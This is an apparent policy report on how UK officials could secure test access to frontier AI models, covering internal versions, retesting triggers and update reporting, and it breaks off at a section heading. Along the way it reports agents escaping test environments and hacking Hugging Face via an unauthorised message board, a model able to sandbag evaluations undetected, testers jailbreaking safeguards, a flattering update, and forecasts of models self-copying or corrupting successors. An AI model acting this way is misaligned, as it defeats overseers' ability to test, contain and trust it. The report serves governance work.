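Capability tests should show what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards or stolen its weights. Testers who have only the ordinary version must first get past the safeguards, which AISI already does as one way of drawing out a model's abilities. For GPT-5.5, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a method that worked on every malicious cyber request tested. That is a small part of a 30-day window, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such methods significantly better than its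 predecessor. As safeguards improve, testers without a helpful-only version will spend more of the window getting past them, and a low score will be harder to interpret.

Safeguard tests need the release configuration, with the same filters, standing instructions and account rules that customers will have. The tester's account can affect the results. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more often for users flagged as potentially high risk. An AISI tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests might well be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter setting than a new customer gets. Officials should ask to test both the ordinary and strict settings.

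Under the two-stage schedule, officials can run capability tests early on a helpful-only version, since most of the relevant skill comes from training. They can test the safeguards near launch, when the developer has finished them. When they repeat the capability tests near launch, they should use a helpful-only version made from the release candidate or a checkpoint close to it.

The helpful-only version and the release candidate usually have different weights, and the training that removes or adds refusals could also change a model's skills. Officials can check by giving both versions the same difficult but harmless tasks, such as long programming jobs that neither would refuse. If the scores match, officials can reasonably treat the helpful-only results as a guide to the release candidate. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, the developer may have made it carelessly, and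 its low scores on dangerous tasks are weak evidence of what the release candidate can do.

### How a developer comes to hold a stronger model

Most reasons for keeping a stronger model in-house are ordinary. A very large model may cost too much to run for millions of customers, so the developer uses it to train a smaller one and sells that. The safeguards may not be ready. Tuning a model for conversation may make it worse at research, in which case the company's own scientists will prefer the version without that tuning. A developer may also be partway through its next model when it launches the current one, which is probably normal for a large company.

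A developer could use the same arrangement to avoid a test, by submitting a modest model for each release, keeping a much stronger one for its own programmers, and describing the stronger one as an experiment. An outsider could not distinguish this from the ordinary cases, because the files and the staff using them would look the same. A notice should therefore not depend on motive. A clause covering versions withheld "in order to avoid testing" would require officials to prove what managers were thinking.

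The description recommended earlier, which covers any model the developer plans to make available outside the company by a stated date, would miss all of these models. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a model can do without being released. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cyber security and biotechnology, which makes them a target for theft and sabotage, including by states. It also says that future internal models could learn harmful behaviour, and might copy themselves within the company's servers without permission or corrupt the training of their successors. These are forecasts, and the argument about theft is more convincing than the one about corrupted successors.

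Internal models already help build their successors. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The Prime Minister read the passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript Byrne published. The institute added that it was highly uncertain how far the process would go. If a model's main use is to produce the next one, officials who wait for a product will always be examining an earlier model.

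### What happened before release in 2026

In July 2026, several agents that OpenAI was testing got past the limits on their test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. They had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The damage came from an internal test, so a rule that applied only when a customer first used a model would not have prevented it.

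The cryptography findings of December 2026 matter more for the UK. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, "while testing unreleased models". The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, but the statement does not mention the UK.

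*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing on 3 December by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid, declined to name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence body. The NSA had announced the day before that AI companies had made the discovery.

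The channel therefore worked to the extent that the NCSC knew enough to brief journalists two days before the companies spoke. But the UK depended on another government's decision to share. Outsiders cannot tell how long the UK waited, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery and Whitehouse gave no date for the American message. AISI may also have had its own information that neither side has mentioned.

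There was earlier evidence that models could do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. AISI had tested Mythos Preview, and partner organisations already had it. By December the findings concerned cryptography that protects the internet today and came from models that no customer had.

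This is good evidence that a model can matter to national security before its release. It is weaker evidence about models that a developer never intends to release, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe the work as part of finding out what their models can do before they release them. An ordinary pre-deployment notice might have covered those models if their launch dates fell within its period. Even with access, AISI might not have made the same discovery, because specialists would first have to think of looking for new mathematics, and finding it could take longer than any of the test windows above. If the government wants to hear about such findings quickly, a duty to report them would help more than a right to test the model.

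### Existing rules on internal use

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to act on what it calls insufficient controls on "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment". Its chapter heading refers to "enforceable containment", which suggests duties with consequences and not just company policies. The committee points to the year's incidents, including AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. An access notice that covered internal versions would help officials judge whether controls were working, but it would not itself keep a model contained.

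California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework covering how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model getting round human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state receives the developer's own conclusions but has no right to test the model.

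The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, asks them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations during development at trigger points they define, for example by time elapsed or computing used. Their report to the EU's AI Office should describe how they have used the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models, but it is due when the model goes on the market. A recital of the EU's AI Act also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that stays inside the company could therefore avoid the report.

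OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra than either set of rules requires. It describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff could not use the model until the company had checked its behaviour. It also encrypted checkpoints, isolated the model more strictly and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, similarly recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test models beforehand for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims.

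An important limit of OpenAI's check is that OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided what counted as a pass. The check also concerned the model's conduct, and a well-behaved model can still be dangerous if stolen. For a drafter, the check is mainly useful because it shows that at least one large developer can identify the moment before internal use begins and stop there, so complying with a notice that refers to that moment would be possible.

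### Three clauses for stronger versions

A clause that covers internal versions has to say who decides whether a version qualifies, on what evidence, and how often.

| Clause | Who decides | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The most capable version in existence" | The developer, by ranking its own versions | Whatever internal scores it has | In principle, whenever it saves a checkpoint |
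| "Any version in internal deployment" | The developer, though officials can check | Logs of who used which version, and for what | Once for each version, when use begins |
| "Any version exceeding the tested one on named tests" | Officials, by choosing the tests and the margin | Scores from tests that the developer runs under stated settings | At fixed points in training, and before internal use |

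"The most capable version in existence" comes closest to what officials want, but it is the hardest of the three to enforce. Capability has no single scale. Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at building attacks but no better at finding flaws, so a developer holding both could honestly name either one. The ranking also depends on configuration, because a weaker model with a larger computing budget may beat a stronger one. During training, the most capable version could change every few hours, and it might be an unfinished experiment that no one will ever use. A developer could cite Lord Justice Upjohn's judgment to argue that it could not tell with reasonable certainty what to hand over.

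"Any version in internal deployment" depends on a fact that the company's own systems record, but "deployment" could be read too narrowly. A developer would say that testing a model isn't deploying it. On that reading, the clause would miss the agents that hacked Hugging Face and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies were testing both. The clause should therefore cover use for any purpose, including testing. That change alone would cover too many versions, since a large developer may try hundreds of variants in a month, most of them for only an afternoon. A minimum period of use, such as 14 days, would exclude nearly all of those.

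If a drafter copied California's three-month reporting schedule, officials might not learn of a model until after its announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after it began using an early version internally. If reports fell due every 91 days, a 42-day period would fall entirely between two of them more than half the time. Under a duty to report within seven days of the fourteenth day of use, officials would have learned about Mythos Preview three weeks before the announcement.

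The clause about named tests replaces an argument about capability with a comparison of scores. Officials choose the tests, so they can focus on the abilities that worry them. But scores vary by chance. Suppose the tested version completed a task in 3 of 10 attempts, and its true success rate is 30 per cent. An identical copy would score 4 or more about 35 per cent of the time. With ten such tests, at least one would show a false improvement 99 per cent of the time, so the clause would in effect cover every new version. If the tested version had instead scored 30 out of 100, and the clause required a gain of ten percentage points, an identical copy would trigger it about 2 per cent of the time on each test. On a task like AISI's simulated network attack, 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens, so the named tests have to be much shorter.

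A test also stops being useful once a tested version scores close to 100 per cent, because no later version can exceed that score by ten points. Officials therefore need the power to substitute harder tests. The developer also has no reason to get the best out of its model when a high score brings official scrutiny, so the notice should fix the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Even that may not be enough, because the model itself could hold back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The company saw this under instruction, not in ordinary use, but officials who rely on a developer's scores should know that it is possible.

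The second and third clauses work better together than alone. The record of use gives AISI a short list of versions, and the scores show which ones deserve attention. A notice could say: "The recipient must report any version it has used for 14 days, for any purpose including testing, with its scores on the tests in the Schedule." AISI could then demand access to a version that outscored the tested one by the stated margin. It should ask for a helpful-only variant here too, because safeguards may soon hide an internal version's abilities much as they hide a public one's. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to their internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

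Two clauses like these would still miss an ability that no named test measures. Cryptographic research, for example, was probably on few people's lists of abilities to test before July 2026.

### Security, research freedom and jurisdiction

Developers will object that every additional person with access to an unreleased model makes theft easier. Their concern is reasonable, because IAPS judges that the industry's current security is probably insufficient against the most capable attackers even without outside testers. Officials can reduce the risk by testing on the developer's own machines, so that the weights never move. But attackers might also use a remote connection set up for testers, and OpenAI's stricter isolation of Astra would protect the model less if the company had to open such a connection to testers in London. For the strongest internal versions, it may be better to send a few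 cleared staff to the developer's premises.

The results need protection as well. A report that an unreleased model can break a particular defence is useful to an attacker who has no access to the model. The companies have restricted access to their cryptographic findings for this reason. The NCSC received its information through classified channels, so the UK has a way to hold such material. But AISI normally publishes much of its work and would have to treat these results differently.

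An access notice need not interrupt research, because researchers can carry on using a version while officials test a copy. The developer would then have to provide some computing and some engineers' time. Critics of mandatory tests object that they would slow down work that protects people. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This would be a good argument against a rule that barred staff from using a model until AISI had finished testing it.

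A subtler form of the objection, and a harder one to answer, is that developers may test less if a high score brings an inspection, because those that test thoroughly will be inspected more often. Requiring every recipient to run the same tests at the same points would remove most of that incentive. Officials could also limit themselves to inspecting a fixed number of internal versions a year, perhaps two for each developer, which would make them choose carefully and give the company some certainty.

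Jurisdiction is the most serious difficulty. When a developer sells a model in the UK, Parliament has an obvious reason to set conditions on the sale. A model that stays on servers in California has no British customers, but its effects may still cross the border, as a weakness in widely used cryptography does. The UK therefore has a legitimate interest in the model, but that interest does not give officials a way to enforce an order.

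Parliament could tie the duty to something developers want to do in the UK, such as selling a model. A company that sold one there would also have to report on its stronger internal versions, and the penalty for refusing would fall on its British business. This would probably be legally workable, but it would increase the risk Jonathan Reynolds described, that developers would withhold their products. A company might accept two weeks of testing as a condition of selling a product, but leave the market rather than show foreign officials its most valuable secret. American export restrictions like those of June 2026 might also forbid it to comply.

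The clauses would be easiest to enforce against developers that do their research in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a UK court could reach its staff and records. The duty would therefore fall most heavily on the companies that had invested most in the country, giving them a reason to move their strongest models elsewhere.

For models held entirely abroad, the government will probably have more success by bargaining. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies could share information about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and government help with security. The UK could offer both to developers that want to build data centres there. It could also ask the United States to agree to a procedure, with a deadline, for passing on findings like those of December. Neither step would give AISI a right to test anything, but a deadline would at least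 limit the delay, which is the part of the December episode that British officials could not control.

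## Which later changes should require fresh access

A developer will keep changing its model after AISI has tested it, and most of the changes won't interest officials. The notice therefore needs a trigger, a rule for deciding which changes are material and so require fresh access. A short list of changes that always require it, together with a comparison of test scores against the last version officials tested, would work better than a trigger based on training compute, the number of calculations that training takes. Training compute would be simpler to use, but it misses changes that AISI would certainly want to examine.

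### AISI's own list

In its early account of how it tests models, the AI Security Institute gave three occasions for testing during a model's life, besides the usual tests around release:

- The model exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, either in training or after release.
- The developer makes a significant change to a released system. AISI's examples include new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular subject, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model themselves.
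- Someone outside the company makes a significant advance, such as better software for running models as agents or a new way round their safeguards.

AISI gave these as examples of when risk might rise, and it did not define "significant". The examples omit looser safeguards and wider release, although either can matter as much as a new tool.

An outside advance, such as a newly published method for defeating the model's filters, is the hardest of these occasions to cover in a notice. A trigger based on the developer's own changes would not apply, and the developer may not know about the advance. The notice could instead let AISI reopen testing on its own initiative, provided it gives written reasons and does so no more than, say, once a year for each model.

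### Six possible triggers

The figures in these rules are illustrations.

| Trigger | Fresh access when... | Misses | Catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | The released weights have a new hash | New tools, looser filters, larger computing budgets | Format conversions and tiny corrections |
| Added training compute | Further training adds more than a third to the original total | Short training with large effects, and all changes of configuration | Long training on harmless material |
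| Measured gains | A score on a named test rises by ten points | Abilities that no test covers | Lucky runs, and gains with no bearing on harm |
| List of change types | The developer makes a listed change, such as adding a tool or loosening a safeguard | Changes that nobody thought to list | Trivial examples of a listed type, such as a calendar tool |
| Wider availability | A new class of user gets the model | Any change for existing users | The same product on sale in another country |
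| Elapsed time | Six months have passed since the last test | Everything that happens in between | Models that have not changed |

A change to the weights is the easiest to verify, since officials only have to compare hashes. Requiring fresh access after every such change would have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. But it would also require a new test by officials whenever a developer corrected a fault in its model, which gives developers a reason to leave small faults alone. New weights justify some quick tests by the developer, but not a full repeat of the officials' testing.

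Wider availability differs from most other changes because the model itself may stay the same. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations. If it had offered the same model to the public a month later, AISI's capability results would still have applied, but the users would have been much less trustworthy. Officials would have needed to retest the safeguards but not the capabilities. Publishing the weights for download is a more serious step, because outsiders can then train the refusals away and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Before publication, officials should know what the model can do without safeguards and after further training.

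Elapsed time works best as a backstop, and the right interval depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies a factor of about 1.7. These estimates compare successive leading models, so they probably overstate how much one product gains from updates. They are still a good reason to set the interval in regulations, where ministers can shorten it.

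### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

American state laws do not specify which of these triggers applies. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

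California therefore lets each large company decide which modifications count as substantial. The company's criteria have some force once published, because the Act requires it to comply with its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report on substantially modified versions, but they do not have to write a framework, so no document sets the criteria for them.

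New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same phrase, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces. According to Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York has also created an office with broad power to make rules under the Act. That office might eventually define the phrase, so a British drafter should check whether it has.

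The vague wording does little harm in these two states because it only determines whether a developer must publish a document, and an ordinary system card is enough. In an access notice, the same wording would determine whether a developer had to give officials access to a model for several weeks. A developer could set its threshold so high that no update met it. If officials disagreed, the developer could argue, following *Miller-Mead*, that the notice was too unclear to obey.

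Part of the Californian approach is still worth copying. The developer knows best what kinds of change it makes, so it could propose which ones should require fresh access, and AISI could accept or amend the proposal before the first test ends. Both sides would then have a written rule that fits the product.

### Training compute and the one-third threshold

The best-known numerical threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the compute used for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute ...". The Commission calls this an indicative criterion for whether the modified model shows "a significant change" in its generality, capabilities or risk. The guidelines offer no other measure of what is significant.

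According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this threshold applies only to downstream companies, because the original developer's later work remains part of the same model's lifecycle. It was not meant to decide when a developer should retest its own model. The European Commission also expects few companies to reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

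The Commission had a sensible reason for using a fraction instead of a fixed number of operations. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Training an existing model on more data leaves the number of weights unchanged, so it cancels out:

added compute ÷ original compute = (weights × added data) ÷ (weights × original data) = added data ÷ original data

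A one-third threshold therefore means about a third more data, whatever the model's size. The reasoning is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks, because a modest amount of well-chosen practice can greatly improve a skill.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold of one third would then be about 1.67 × 10^26. An update that uses 10^26 operations adds only 20 per cent, so it would fall below the threshold even if the old version completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the new one in all 10. Another developer might add 40 per cent by teaching a similar model dozens of extra languages, and would have to let officials test it even though it had become no more dangerous. A threshold of 10 per cent would catch the first update, but also many more like the second.

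Compute also says nothing about changes made after training, such as the better harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on puzzle games.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, required the company to do a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that condition if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

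Anthropic's fourfold threshold is far higher than the European threshold of one-third. If each update adds 20 per cent to the running total, the second update crosses the European threshold, at 1.44 times the original, but only the eighth crosses Anthropic's, at 4.3 times. The comparison is rough because better methods would raise the effective figure sooner. Anthropic's six-month rule covered improvements that the compute figure might not reflect, so even a company with full access to its own training records did not rely on compute alone.

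### Lists of changes in the EU Code and at OpenAI

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is closer to what an access notice needs, because it covers a developer's updates to its own model. Companies that sign it write a Model Report explaining why the model's serious risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives no figure for "materially", but it lists examples:

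- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, for instance through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing a model uses to answer).
- People start to use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or one like it.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
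- A condition occurs that the developer itself had named in advance as one that would defeat its justification.

The last of these would be particularly useful in a notice. A developer might have told officials that its model was safe to sell because its filters blocked nearly all dangerous biology requests. If it later narrowed those filters, it could hardly deny that the change was material. The Code's examples also cover outside developments, so they are broader than any trigger based only on changes to the weights.

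A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if the company will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A UK notice could adopt the exception for unchanged models as it stands. The exception for models about to be succeeded needs more care, because an older model can stay in use after its successor launches. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was still answering the cyber security requests that Fable 5.1's filters had flagged.

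The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing frontier model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights. It also covers incremental updates judged to bring unexpectedly large increases in capability. The word "unexpectedly" leaves a gap because a developer could say it expected a large increase that it had planned, though it might well treat the result as a new model anyway.

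In June 2026, the United States government set out to create a voluntary framework for seeing leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so a British drafter cannot tell whether it covers updates.

### How many attempts a measured gain takes

Measured gains come closest to what officials care about, but scores vary by chance, so a test needs enough attempts to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The number of attempts depends on two choices. The first is the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and researchers usually set it at 5 per cent. The second is power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a stated size, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent.

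Suppose the tested version succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the update raises this to 60 per cent. The standard formula for the number of attempts, n, with each version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power, and 0.45 is the average of the two success rates. The numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so n is about 42 attempts per version. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs nearly 50. With only ten attempts per version, it would detect this doubling of the success rate about 12 per cent of the time.

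Smaller gains need far more attempts:

| True change in success rate | Attempts needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 42 |
| 30% to 50% | 93 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 |
| 30% to 34% | 2,134 |

A developer could run a task as long as AISI's simulated network attack 42 times for a major release, but would reasonably object to doing so every month. Short tests take much less work. For example, detecting the rise in failed answers to harmful requests between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would take about 1,060 prompts per version, most of which need only one reply. The named tests should therefore include safety tests, and a fall in a safety score should count in the same way as a rise in a capability score.

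A fixed margin can still miss a real gain. If the tested version scored 30 out of 100 and a score of 40 triggers fresh access, a new version with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach the trigger only about 54 per cent of the time. Officials could set the margin a little below the gain that worries them and have the developer repeat the test when a score is close to the trigger.

Some existing tests can no longer measure improvement. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

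### Why the comparison should be with the last tested version

A developer may release many small updates instead of one large one. Suppose officials tested a version that scored 30 per cent, a gain of ten percentage points requires fresh access, and each of five updates adds four points. The last column assumes that officials test the third update.

| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the version originally tested | Gain over the last tested version |
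|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | 30% | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 34% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 38% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 42% | 4 | 12 | 12, so officials test it |
| Update 4 | 46% | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Update 5 | 50% | 4 | 20 | 8 |

Suppose a rule requires fresh access when an update raises a model's score by ten points or more, and the developer compares each update only with the one before. Five updates could each gain less than ten points yet leave customers with a model that scores 20 points higher than the one officials examined, and the developer would have followed the rule throughout. This could happen unintentionally, since frequent small updates are a normal way to improve software, but a developer could also split one large update into five to avoid a test.

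Comparing every update with the version originally tested catches the increase at the third update, but the fourth and fifth also exceed ten points, so officials would have to test three versions in a row. If each update is instead compared with the last tested version, officials test only the third. The untested gain then stays below ten points, apart from measurement error.

Compute thresholds should also count successive updates together. Two updates that each add 20 per cent fall below a one-third threshold if the developer measures them separately, but together they add 44 per cent.

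Existing practice supports measuring changes from the last fully assessed model. Anthropic's 2024 policy measured progress this way. Under the AI Office's Code, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" only by comparing it with a reference model that has completed the full risk process or was on the market before the Code. A model that received a lighter assessment because it resembled the reference does not seem to qualify as the next reference. The Code lets companies disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the fixed reference stops those increases from building up unnoticed.

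The developer would have to keep the last tested version runnable, with its settings, to run both versions under the same conditions. If officials replaced a test that had become too easy, the old version would need a score on the new test too. Storing one extra copy of the weights costs a large developer very little.

### One simple rule or several

With a single rule, the developer can work out in advance whether an update will require a test, a court can decide a dispute from one fact, and AISI can predict its workload. Extra triggers also produce more false alarms. If each of six triggers independently fired on 10 per cent of harmless updates, 47 per cent of those updates would set off at least one.

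The case for combining triggers rests on how differently they treat real changes. Here are five changes that developers or testers have made or planned, and one that could happen at any time:

| Change | New weights | One-third more compute | Ten-point gain on named tests | List of change types | Wider availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery update | Yes | Probably not | No, as no launch test measured flattery | Only if retraining is listed | No |
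| Later Mythos Preview checkpoint | Yes | Probably not | Yes, on "Cooling Tower" | Only if retraining is listed | No |
| Revised safeguards on GPT-5.5 | Probably not | No | No | Yes, if it lists any change to tested safeguards | No |
| Looser cyber safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | No | No | No, if the tests run without filters | Yes | Only if they count as new users |
| Better harness for GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Yes, if the tests use it | Yes, if it lists harness changes | No |
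| A newly published way round the safeguards | No | No | No | No | No |

A trigger based on elapsed time would eventually catch all six cases, but perhaps months late. A trigger set at one-third more compute would probably have caught none of them. The cases come from the public record and are not a random sample of updates, so they do not show how often each trigger would fail.

A list of change types works best for deciding when to require fresh access, but only because it can include almost anything. A list that covers retraining, safeguards, tools and wider release is really a combination of triggers. If it requires fresh access after every retraining, it also has the earlier problem of testing trivial corrections.

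The notice can avoid this by having the developer run the named tests on new weights, and requiring fresh access only if the scores have moved by the stated margin since the last tested version. Other changes would require access whatever the scores: loosening a safeguard that AISI had tested, giving the model a kind of tool or a computing budget that the tested configuration lacked, and opening the model to the general public or publishing its weights. If six months passed without any of these events, officials could test again, provided the model or its configuration had changed. Added compute would then not be a separate trigger.

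"Loosening" needs its own test, because developers rarely describe an update that way. A filter that interrupts fewer harmless conversations may also let more dangerous ones through. The developer could run the old and new filters on a fixed set of dangerous requests that AISI holds. The update would count as loosening if the share blocked fell by more than a stated margin. This test would not have caught the changes to GPT-5.5, since OpenAI was trying to strengthen the safeguards and the updated safeguards may well have blocked more. Where AISI has found a way past a safeguard, it should therefore also be able to test the repair.

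Fresh access could also involve only a partial test. The Code lets companies reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate, and an access notice could allow the same. Officials would examine only the filters after a change of filter, and only the affected subjects after a gain on one named test. This answers much of the objection to having several triggers, because a false alarm would take up a few days of the developer's time instead of a month. Officials would also be less reluctant to use the power when a change looked small but they were not sure.

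## How developers would report changes and how quickly officials must respond

Officials can apply a trigger only to changes they know about, and the developer always knows first. An access notice therefore needs a reporting procedure as well as a definition of a material change. The developer would sort each change into one of the three kinds below. If AISI did not answer a report of a material change within three working days, the developer could go ahead. The time limits are illustrative, and ministers should set the real ones in regulations.

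| Kind of change | What the developer does | What AISI can do | When the developer may release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Records it and sends AISI a list every month | Test a random sample after release | At once |
| Material | Reports it before release | Choose no test, a one-week test or a two-week test | When AISI declines to test, when the test ends, or after three working days without an answer |
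| Urgent repair | Releases it and reports it within 24 hours | Test it after release | At once |

Regulators of gambling, medical devices, telecommunications and online platforms already use most of these steps, though none of them uses all of them together.

### Sorting updates into major and minor

Online casinos update their games constantly, and most updates are trivial. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* classes an update as major if it may affect a game's fairness. An approved outside laboratory, called a test house, must then retest the game, and the operator must send the report to the Commission before releasing the update. The operator can release a minor update after testing it in-house.

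The Gambling Commission classifies updates by their possible effect, not their size. It treats a new hat colour for a game character as minor, but a rewrite of how the software builds its grid of symbols as major, even if the operator only wanted the game to run faster and left the rules alone. An access notice should sort changes the same way. However, nearly all new weights would be major if AISI applied the Commission's standard strictly, so scores on the named tests should determine whether new weights count as a major change.

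Gambling operators classify their own updates, which gives them a reason to call everything minor. The Gambling Commission requires them to record each change with its classification, the justification and a manager's authorisation. Under the Commission's audit rules, a test house also checks a random sample of updates once a year for wrong classifications. AISI could do the same, but a small sample would often miss a single misclassified update. If a developer labels eight updates minor in a year and AISI checks two, AISI has a 25 per cent chance of finding the error if one is misclassified, and a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error if three are.

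A gambling operator that is unsure about an update is expected to consult the laboratory that first tested the game, and a developer should be able to consult AISI in the same way. When an operator updates a platform that runs hundreds of games, it retests a representative sample of them. A developer that changes a filter used in all its products could likewise give AISI access to two or three of them.

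Fairness is much easier to measure than danger, though. If a game is designed to return 95 per cent of stakes to players, a laboratory can play it automatically many thousands of times and compare the result with that figure. A frontier model has no equivalent figure to test against. A casino that breaks the technical standards also breaches a condition of its licence. AI developers have no UK licence, so the Act would need its own penalties for a false classification.

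### Agreeing changes in advance

Makers of medical software can avoid some repeat assessments by writing a predetermined change control plan. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the plan sets out which changes the maker may make, how it will make them safely and their impact. American law has explicitly authorised the Food and Drug Administration to accept such plans since 2022, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

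The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports the plans, but UK law had no formal provision for them when the agency held a workshop on the subject in February 2026. It published draft regulations in May. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), a UK approved body would have to approve each plan, and the maker could then carry out any change within it without full recertification. The firm expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to come into force in June 2027, so a drafter should check whether ministers have made them.

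A developer that revises its filters every month could agree a similar plan with AISI. A new filter might count as a minor change if it blocks at least 97 of 100 dangerous requests from a set that AISI holds, and if nothing else changes. The developer and AISI would then debate the limit once rather than at every monthly revision.

New weights fit such a plan less well. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records participants' views, not MHRA policy. Participants thought a plan could cover refined prompts and small adjustments to how a device uses its model, but that switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually fall outside it. They also wanted to exclude any change whose effects the maker could not monitor. A plan under an access notice should therefore cover filters, instructions and tools, and leave new weights to the named tests.

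Participants considered a device's intended purpose the main guide to what a plan can cover. They agreed, for example, that extending a tool from adults to children would probably need a new assessment. A general-purpose model has no comparable purpose, so the limits of its plan have to be based on test results and safeguards. Participants also worried that several small changes, each within the plan, could together make a device riskier, which is another reason to compare each update with the last tested version.

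### Reporting a material change

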